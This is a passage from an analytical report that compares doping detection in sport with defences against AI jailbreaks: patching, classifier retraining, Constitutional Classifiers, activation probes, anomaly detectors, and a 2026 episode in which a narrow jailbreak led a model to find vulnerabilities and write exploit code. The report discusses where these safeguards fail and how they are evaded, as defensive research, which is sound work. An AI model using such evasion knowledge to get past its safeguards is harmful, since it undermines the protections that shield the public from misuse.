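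Dehydration can have nearly as large an effect. If an athlete loses 5% of their blood volume as fluid, a haemoglobin reading of 150 g/L rises to about 158. Endurance training lowers the reading by increasing the fluid in the blood. That could conceal doping, since the concentration may stay normal while total haemoglobin rises. Dragčević and colleagues list fluid volume among the factors the passport still doesn't adequately correct for. Measuring total haemoglobin, as Ashenden and colleagues did, would avoid the problem, and researchers are looking for practical ways to do something similar.

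Illness can cause fluid loss too, but Schumacher and Pottgiesser found in 2011 that a stomach infection was unlikely to make blood values as abnormal as doping does. The effects of some common kinds of bleeding have been less certain. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* warns that kidney disease and intense exercise can also change the composition of urine and produce atypical results in direct tests for EPO.

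Sample handling caused more trouble in the passport's early years. Athletes blamed differences between the organisations that collected samples, and Dragčević and colleagues report that authorities rejected 5–8% of the flagged samples as inadmissible. WADA introduced detailed rules on collection and transport partly in response. Some variation remains even under standard procedures. In the World Championships data, the average Abnormal Blood Profile Score was 0.28 lower in the evening than in the morning, a larger gap than the 0.16 between the two championships.

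### Disputed cases

Athletes who contested passport cases have had mixed results. Wanjiru was banned. In New Zealand, three experts agreed that blood doping was the only explanation for another athlete's abnormal result, and the athlete responded with academic research. Two of the experts dismissed it, but it raised enough doubt in the third that the authorities dropped the case. By late 2022, eight years into the programme, New Zealand had not banned anyone on passport evidence alone.

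The passport charge against Simona Halep divided two tribunals. The first upheld it in September 2023, before CAS dismissed it on appeal.

None of this gives a false positive rate for the whole process. A dropped charge may mean that the athlete was clean or only that the evidence was too weak. The unanimity rule protects clean athletes, but it must also let some dopers escape charges. This is tolerable because those athletes remain under observation and testers can test them again.

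### Performance as a sign of doping

Effective doping should improve an athlete's results, which are public and free to collect. Montagna and Hopker tested whether a statistical model could identify dopers from these results. They assembled 56,000 shot-put results from 1,115 athletes and focused on the 352 who competed in 2012, 13 of whom were convicted of doping at some point in their careers. They trained the model on 300 of the 352 and used it to predict the doping status of the other 52, two of whom had convictions.

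The model scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen doped athlete gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at the cut-off that Montagna and Hopker discuss, the model classified both doped athletes as clean. They attribute the good result mainly to the model's correct classification of the 50 presumed clean athletes.

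The headline figure is fragile because the test set has only two dopers and 50 clean athletes. They form just 100 pairs of one doped and one clean athlete, and every pair includes one of the same two dopers. Calling everyone clean would have been right for 50 of the 52 athletes, or 96%, and would have caught neither doper. A model can also rank athletes well while scoring them all below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off might have caught the two, but choosing it after seeing their scores would be little evidence that it would catch the next doper.

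The study had other problems. Some athletes presumed clean may have doped without detection. The model treated athletes as doped if they had been convicted at any time in their careers, so a convicted athlete's 2012 results may have had nothing to do with drugs. It could not properly account for ageing over several years or for seasonal training. Montagna and Hopker did find that the doped athletes threw about one metre further on average early in the season. They propose using unexpected improvements to decide whom to test.

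Hopker and colleagues later ran a larger, better-designed study of about 340,000 results from more than 12,000 runners over 100 and 800 metres. They measured how much each athlete improved in a year compared with others of the same age. The best version had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 for predicting who would later commit a doping violation. This is lower than the shot-put figure but much more believable, although there were still few violators at any one age (at most 26).

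Undetected dopers probably make the model look worse than it is. When it gives a high score to a doper whom nobody has caught, the evaluation counts that as a mistake. Hopker and colleagues calculate the effect as follows, assuming that no clean athlete is ever convicted and that every doper is equally likely to be caught:

observed AUC = (1 − *r*) × 0.5 + *r* × true AUC

Here *r* is the share of athletes without a violation who are clean. If 21.2% of all athletes dope and authorities catch one in ten of them, *r* is about 0.81, and an observed AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.81. That could help authorities choose whom to test first, but it would be far from enough to convict anyone, because a clean athlete can also have a very good year.

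### Cases, samples and cost

The passport led directly to more than 180 sanctions between 2009 and 2022, or about 14 a year, according to the Sport Integrity Commission. Direct tests produce far more. For 2018, WADA (2020) counted 1,923 violations, of which 1,640 came from positive tests and 283 from other evidence. For 2020, when the pandemic almost halved testing, WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report* (2023) lists 672 from positive tests and 263 from other evidence. The violations based on other evidence include passport cases but also offences such as missing tests or tampering with samples, so these figures give only an upper limit on the number of passport cases.

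Even in athletics, the passport accounts for a minority of cases. The Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) managed 100 international-level cases in 2024. It counted 26 that year that were not based on a positive test, and these included missed tests, tampering, evasion and old Russian cases as well as passport cases.

Dragčević and colleagues give a much higher figure, 16% of cases from 2014 to 2020 in which the passport revealed violations. It is unclear what they count as a case. The figure cannot be the share of all violations that were established through the passport, because 16% of the violations in 2018 alone would be about 300, more than the passport produced in its first 13 years.

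Sample counts give a rough idea of the effort behind each sanction. Laboratories analysed 36,401 passport blood samples in 2019, alongside 278,047 samples for direct tests, according to WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2023). At 14 sanctions a year, that would be one sanction per 2,600 passport blood samples, compared with one positive result per 103 samples for direct tests. This comparison is unfair to the passport because some positive tests never lead to a sanction, for example when the athlete has a medical exemption, and because a drug found after a passport flag counts as a positive test.

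The American cyclo-cross rider Katie Compton is an example of the second. Her urine sample from September 2020 tested negative, but her passport showed an abnormality. The US agency had the sample reanalysed with a more specialised isotope test, which was positive, and she accepted a four-year ban. New Zealand has also used passport data this way, which led to a two-year ban for an athlete in an Olympic sport. Nobody seems to know how many such cases exist worldwide, so the passport's total contribution is uncertain.

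The steroid module is probably cheap to add, since it uses urine that authorities already collect for direct tests. The blood module costs more for each athlete, because it needs a series of separate samples, refrigerated transport and quick analysis. Both need software, staff to manage the records and experts to review the flags.

Sports authorities have also continued direct testing. They took 267,645 samples for direct tests in 2012, when the passport was three years old, and 278,047 in 2019. In 2023 the number reached 288,865, up 12.5% on the year before, while passport blood samples rose by 10.8%, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. ITA (2025) reported that both its sample collection and its passport programme grew in 2024. The passport is therefore a precedent for adding profiling to existing checks but not for replacing them, since many of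 the bans it contributes to still require a direct test to find the drug.

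## Blocking known jailbreaks and forbidden content

If AI companies added profiling, they would presumably keep their existing checks, as sports authorities did. How much profiling could add depends on what patching and content classifiers already stop and what drawbacks they have.

### The patching cycle

A patch starts when someone finds a jailbreak. That person may be a researcher who reports it for a reward, an employee who spots it in stored traffic, or a user who posts it online. The developer then reproduces it to confirm that it works and find out why. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a reported jailbreak that seemed to defeat Anthropic's new classifiers completely. The cause was a software fault that let answers run on for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged them, so retraining the classifier would not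 have fixed it.

The next step is to extend the patch to reworded versions. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn a single observed jailbreak into variants aimed at other harmful requests, generating 1,000 variants for each of six types of attack. The most successful method used these variants, along with harmless conversations, to retrain a classifier that screens users' requests. With one real example of each type, it made new attacks of the same types succeed over 240 times less often, and modified versions absent from the training data over 15 times less often. Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well against the original types but lost much more of their effect against the modified versions, as one would expect of signatures.

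A retrained classifier may start refusing harmless requests, so the developer has to test it on ordinary conversations before deploying it. Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold of their retrained classifier to keep its refusal rate the same. Without a check like this, a patch can look effective only because the classifier has become stricter about everything. The developer has to repeat the process when the next jailbreak appears.

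Peng and colleagues proposed patching jailbreaks quickly instead of searching for an unbreakable defence, after attackers had publicly broken a leading defence within hours of its release. Their approach assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's answers, because it can't patch one it hasn't noticed. Even a quick patch usually comes after at least one success, and the provider can't take back instructions that an attacker has already copied.

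### Retraining as jailbreaks change

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for the new prompts, because paying people to label them all would be too expensive for a large service. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. It worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector could still recognise a slightly altered jailbreak, and training on that one helped it recognise the next alteration.

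However, the method needs enough human-labelled data to start with. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%, given different initial amounts of this data.

| Detector | Started with one month of data | Started with one week of data |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

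A detector that starts with too little data mislabels more prompts and then trains on those wrong labels. If it labels a new attack as harmless, that attack becomes an example of harmless use. In the same way, a doped sample that passes as clean can become part of an athlete's baseline in the biological passport.

Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. It starts with prompts that have drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, and the system tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the jailbreak as real. The method needs no examples of earlier attacks because it detects jailbreaks by their effects, as the passport detects doping.

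Active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector on the 2023 data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. But Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automated attack that were new to both methods. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14%. Since active monitoring needs several extra model runs and works only after the model has answered, its best use is probably to find new jailbreaks for analysts to patch.

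The benchmark probably makes retraining look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only 76 texts. Piet and colleagues sampled these texts by their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website and paired them with different harmful requests, so the same text could recur for months. Jailbreaks also made up about 17% of all prompts, far more than in ordinary traffic, and the study assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse, but weaker evidence that weekly retraining would recover nearly all of the loss in a real service.

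### Classifiers built from a written policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take their definition of harm from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. The list includes permitted topics so that the classifier doesn't refuse too much.

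Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write requests and answers for the categories on the list. They then translated and paraphrased this material and applied known jailbreak techniques to it, so that the training data would include the same content in many forms. They also used a model to generate new attacks. Finally, they added harmless conversations and trained two classifiers on the combined data. If the policy changes, the developer can repeat the process without waiting to collect real attacks.

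One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, this second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compared combinations of defences on a sample of attack prompts. About 14% succeeded against safety training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

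Most of those prompts came from a bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six.

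This result came from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model without classifiers. But it covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty hunters never attacked it. The 2025 research therefore showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and that they could be practical to run, but not that one system could do both.

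Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Like Redwood Research's calculation about repeated queries, this assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can expect to get past the classifiers at almost every step, so the number of steps offers little protection.

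### Cheaper classifiers with more context

The 2025 output classifier checked only the answer, so it could miss harmful content that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with one that checks the question and answer together. The new classifier made jailbreaks harder to find but cost 50% more to run than the older system.

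They reduced the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. The first stage can afford many false alarms because a flag leads only to another check, not to a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal signals. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

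final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of eight weapons questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
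|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses only 3.5% as much computing as the old classifiers. If the old classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new ones would add less than 1%.

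The gain in security is less certain. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which did not work on all eight questions. At the old design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 such jailbreaks on average. If discoveries are independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. No one found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe during its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

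Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they ran the old design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the apparent improvement does not come from the new design.

Classifiers can make misuse harder even when they fail to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that disguised the content. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to use such a disguise gets a much less capable assistant. However, the gap between the two results suggests that someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

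### Reading the model's internal signals

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe learns to recognise harmful content from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score:

token score = **w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of activations, and **w** and *b* are values the probe learns from labelled examples. To get the score, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight in **w**, adds up the results and adds *b*. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

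Google DeepMind has tested probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the simplest design, which averages the scores of all the tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens, and 20 consecutive harmful tokens score +4 while the others score −1, the average is −0.95 and the prompt looks harmless. The paper's preferred design averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here would be +4. This design missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts.

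They compared the new probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short, direct attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
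| Missed existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that an AI had rewritten | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is remarkably good given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much, but both classifiers make a lot of mistakes. They miss some attacks because Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold that treats a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The lowest overall error came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, around 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margin of error on the improvement is wide. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

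Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their results also show why content classifiers struggle with cybersecurity. A harmless question about a security flaw can look almost the same as an attacker's request, and better training can't help a classifier tell them apart if the text doesn't contain the information it needs.

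### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

One response to this uncertainty is to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" between those the company is happy to answer and those it really wants to stop.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier rates each request from 0 to 1, and seriously harmful requests score 0.7 or more. The developer could block only those requests but sets the threshold at 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 works only on requests within that margin. A request that would have scored 0.55 gets through at 0.35, but the classifier still blocks a seriously harmful request whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.5 would let the harmful request through as well.

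Anthropic used an unusually large margin for Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills released in June 2026. In a later post, Anthropic divided security work into four categories. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though security professionals do this legitimately. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls partly inside the margin, so the classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large share. They should allow clearly harmless work such as debugging, but they block some of that too because of the margin.

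Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful high-risk work is who is doing it and with what permission. It expects to keep blocking high-risk work until it can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Content classifiers can't reliably make this distinction from the request alone, which is one reason to want information about the user as well.

The margin makes a model less useful, but Anthropic reduced the inconvenience by having a weaker model answer blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed higher-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about the switch. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

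### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Fable 5 had similar abilities to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. The decision to release Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

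Before the release, teams that included the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of the finding and, on 12 June, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The order used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported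 that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department issued it.

The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the concern in detail, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

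Anthropic's main technical argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. This is strong evidence that the finding did little to increase the risk. Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work within the safety margin is less convincing, because its own later list puts exploit development in the high-risk category that the classifiers are meant to block. The safeguards seem to have partly failed, even if the failure did little harm.

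The government also had some reason for caution. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days of the release. Tests on other models could show officials that this jailbreak was minor, but not whether someone would soon find a broader one.

Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Nasr and colleagues, who argue that stopping adaptive attackers is extremely difficult and may be impossible. If they are right, requiring models to have no jailbreaks would amount to a ban on models. A more practical aim is to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to notice them quickly. To help it notice them, Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it said carried real costs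 with customers.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a patch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in everyday coding. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement of the old safeguards is notable because the same department had sent the order.

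On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

The episode shows that a company can complete the whole patching cycle for a jailbreak in less than three weeks. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a patch will usually work less well against modified versions, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for those. The patch also did not settle the dispute over whether the original finding justified a suspension.

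### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Security teams rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned.

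The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
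- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from finding it.

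This approach makes sense for deciding what to patch first. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The approach also supports Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. But a government might reasonably give more weight to what a jailbreak implies about the safeguards, since a harmless result can still reveal a weakness that someone could use for something worse.

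The ratings will also depend on who chooses the models for comparison. As widely available models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower for capability gain, even if attackers can do just as much damage with it. A company that can test many rival models can more easily argue for a low score than an outside researcher with a single jailbreak.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own standard for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the standard also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easily someone could deploy it.

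## Detecting unusual prompts, conversations and batches

Anomaly detection might catch jailbreaks that nobody has reported, which a provider can't yet rate or patch. It doesn't always require a record of who sent what, because a provider can look for anomalies in a single prompt, one conversation, or a batch of prompts from many anonymous users.

These methods detect only that something is unusual, and many unusual prompts are harmless. Unlike active monitoring, which tries a suspected jailbreak on other harmful requests, they do not check whether the model gave harmful help.

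### Filters for improbable text

The earliest of these detectors were a response to automated attacks that added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. A language model estimates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it, so it can also measure how improbable a whole text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

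A perplexity of 100 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. Gibberish has far higher perplexity than ordinary writing.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects any prompt above a perplexity threshold. It let through at most 1% of the gibberish attacks on each of five models. But it rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time rejected about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many for a real service, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

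The filter could not recognise harm, and its designers did not expect it to. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed.

Perplexity filters work poorly against readable jailbreaks. *AutoDAN* (2023) reported attack text with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal users' prompts, which means the attacks were more predictable than ordinary writing. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

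Later tests of perplexity filters were also discouraging. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a different attack raised the average perplexity of only nine of 21 texts. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. A perplexity filter worked against unreadable attacks but did poorly against readable ones, and code, web addresses and mathematics could cause false alarms.

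### Comparing hidden states with those of normal prompts

Newer detectors examine the model's activations, also called hidden states. The probes described in the previous section learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless, while an anomaly detector can use the same activations but learns mainly what they look like for normal prompts. A model processes text through a series of layers (about 30 in the small models in these studies), each of which revises the activations, so a detector can also track how they change from layer to layer.

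*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states in a model's middle layers to estimate how uncertain the model is about each next token, then measures how steadily this uncertainty rises or falls over the prompt. For harmful requests, uncertainty tended to fall in Llama and Qwen models and to rise in Gemma. The method needs no training beyond finding out which direction applies to a model.

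They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary prompts, then with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | AUC against ordinary prompts | AUC against harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The scores in the last column are worse than guessing. On the Llama model, a harmless lookalike would be rated more suspicious than a harmful prompt about two times in three. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their measure responds to how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful.

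Nikolenko and colleagues point out that most real prompts are routine, so the overall false positive rate need not be high. That is reasonable, but the false alarms would fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and crime novelists. The good results against ordinary prompts also need more checking. They did not test whether the harmful prompts got harmful answers, and they leave a comparison with simpler signals, such as the prompt's length or topic, to future work.

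*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to cope better with lookalikes. It uses a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For each new prompt, the detector ranks all 1,600 at every layer by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records how high the harmless ones rank.

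In a simplified example with invented figures, the nearest harmless prompt might rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 over five layers for an ordinary request. For a jailbreak, it might rank 3, 40, 85, 20 and 2, because the jailbreak resembles harmful requests in the middle layers and harmless ones by the end. A detector that used only the last layer would find almost no difference between the two. An anomaly detector trained on the harmless prompts' lists of ranks would flag the jailbreak's list as unusual.

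Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four models and ten kinds of jailbreak, and its average AUC on each model was between 0.92 and 0.95. In a separate test on one kind of jailbreak, it caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake.

Earlier hidden-state detectors performed very differently on the same test. HSF flagged 32% of the alarming but harmless prompts and caught 38% of the jailbreaks, while SaP flagged 3% of the harmless prompts and caught 73% of the jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues added harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, SaP's false alarms fell to 1%, but it caught only 41% of the jailbreaks. Training a detector on more harmless but unusual prompts can therefore make it miss more attacks.

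The 2% figure probably makes the new method look better than it is. Its reference bank included 200 alarming but harmless prompts from the benchmark that supplied the test prompts. The bank's harmful prompts also came partly from the collection of requests that Zhang and colleagues turned into the jailbreaks. When they built the bank from one harmless and one harmful dataset at a time, the average AUC was 0.88, and one combination reached only 0.82.

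The method is also only partly anomaly detection. It needs examples of harmful requests, though not of jailbreaks, so it partly measures how similar a prompt is to known harmful requests. That may be why it handles lookalikes better than a method that measures only changes in uncertainty.

### The path of a conversation

Some jailbreaks develop over several turns, and each message may look normal on its own. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path. An encoder turns each message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers, which act as coordinates, so messages with similar wording or meaning lie close together. A classifier then analyses the shape of the path these points form.

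Two of the simplest features are the length of the path and the straight-line distance between its ends. Suppose a conversation moves in two dimensions from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). The path is 3 + 4 = 7 units long, but its ends are 5 units apart. Dividing 5 by 7 gives a "directness" of about 0.71. A conversation that moved in a straight line would score 1, and one that returned to its starting point would score 0. Other features measure how fast the conversation moves, when it jumps suddenly, and how long it keeps moving in one direction.

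Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 automated attacks of up to eight turns on four models, and 69.6% succeeded. They trained classifiers to distinguish the successful attacks from the failed ones, with an AUC of 0.991.

Almost all of that separation came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always continued to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They calculate that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation (measured as squared discriminability).

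A weak signal remained and was already present in the first two turns, which alone gave an AUC of 0.61. With all six turns, the best version identified 68% of the attacks that would succeed, but only 32% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 22% for random guessing.

Even this result covers a small and unusual group of successful attacks. The six-turn comparison kept practically all the failures but only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes (12%), because the other 88% had succeeded before the sixth turn. An early warning would be most useful against those fast attacks, and the comparison provides no evidence about them.

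The more serious problem is that PsychoPass compares successful attacks with failed ones, and its data include no ordinary conversations. Its results therefore don't measure how often the method would flag a harmless user. A student who begins with general background and asks for more and more detail might follow much the same path as an attacker. The method also needs labelled attacks to train its classifier, although a provider could apply anomaly detection to the same features by learning the usual paths of harmless conversations.

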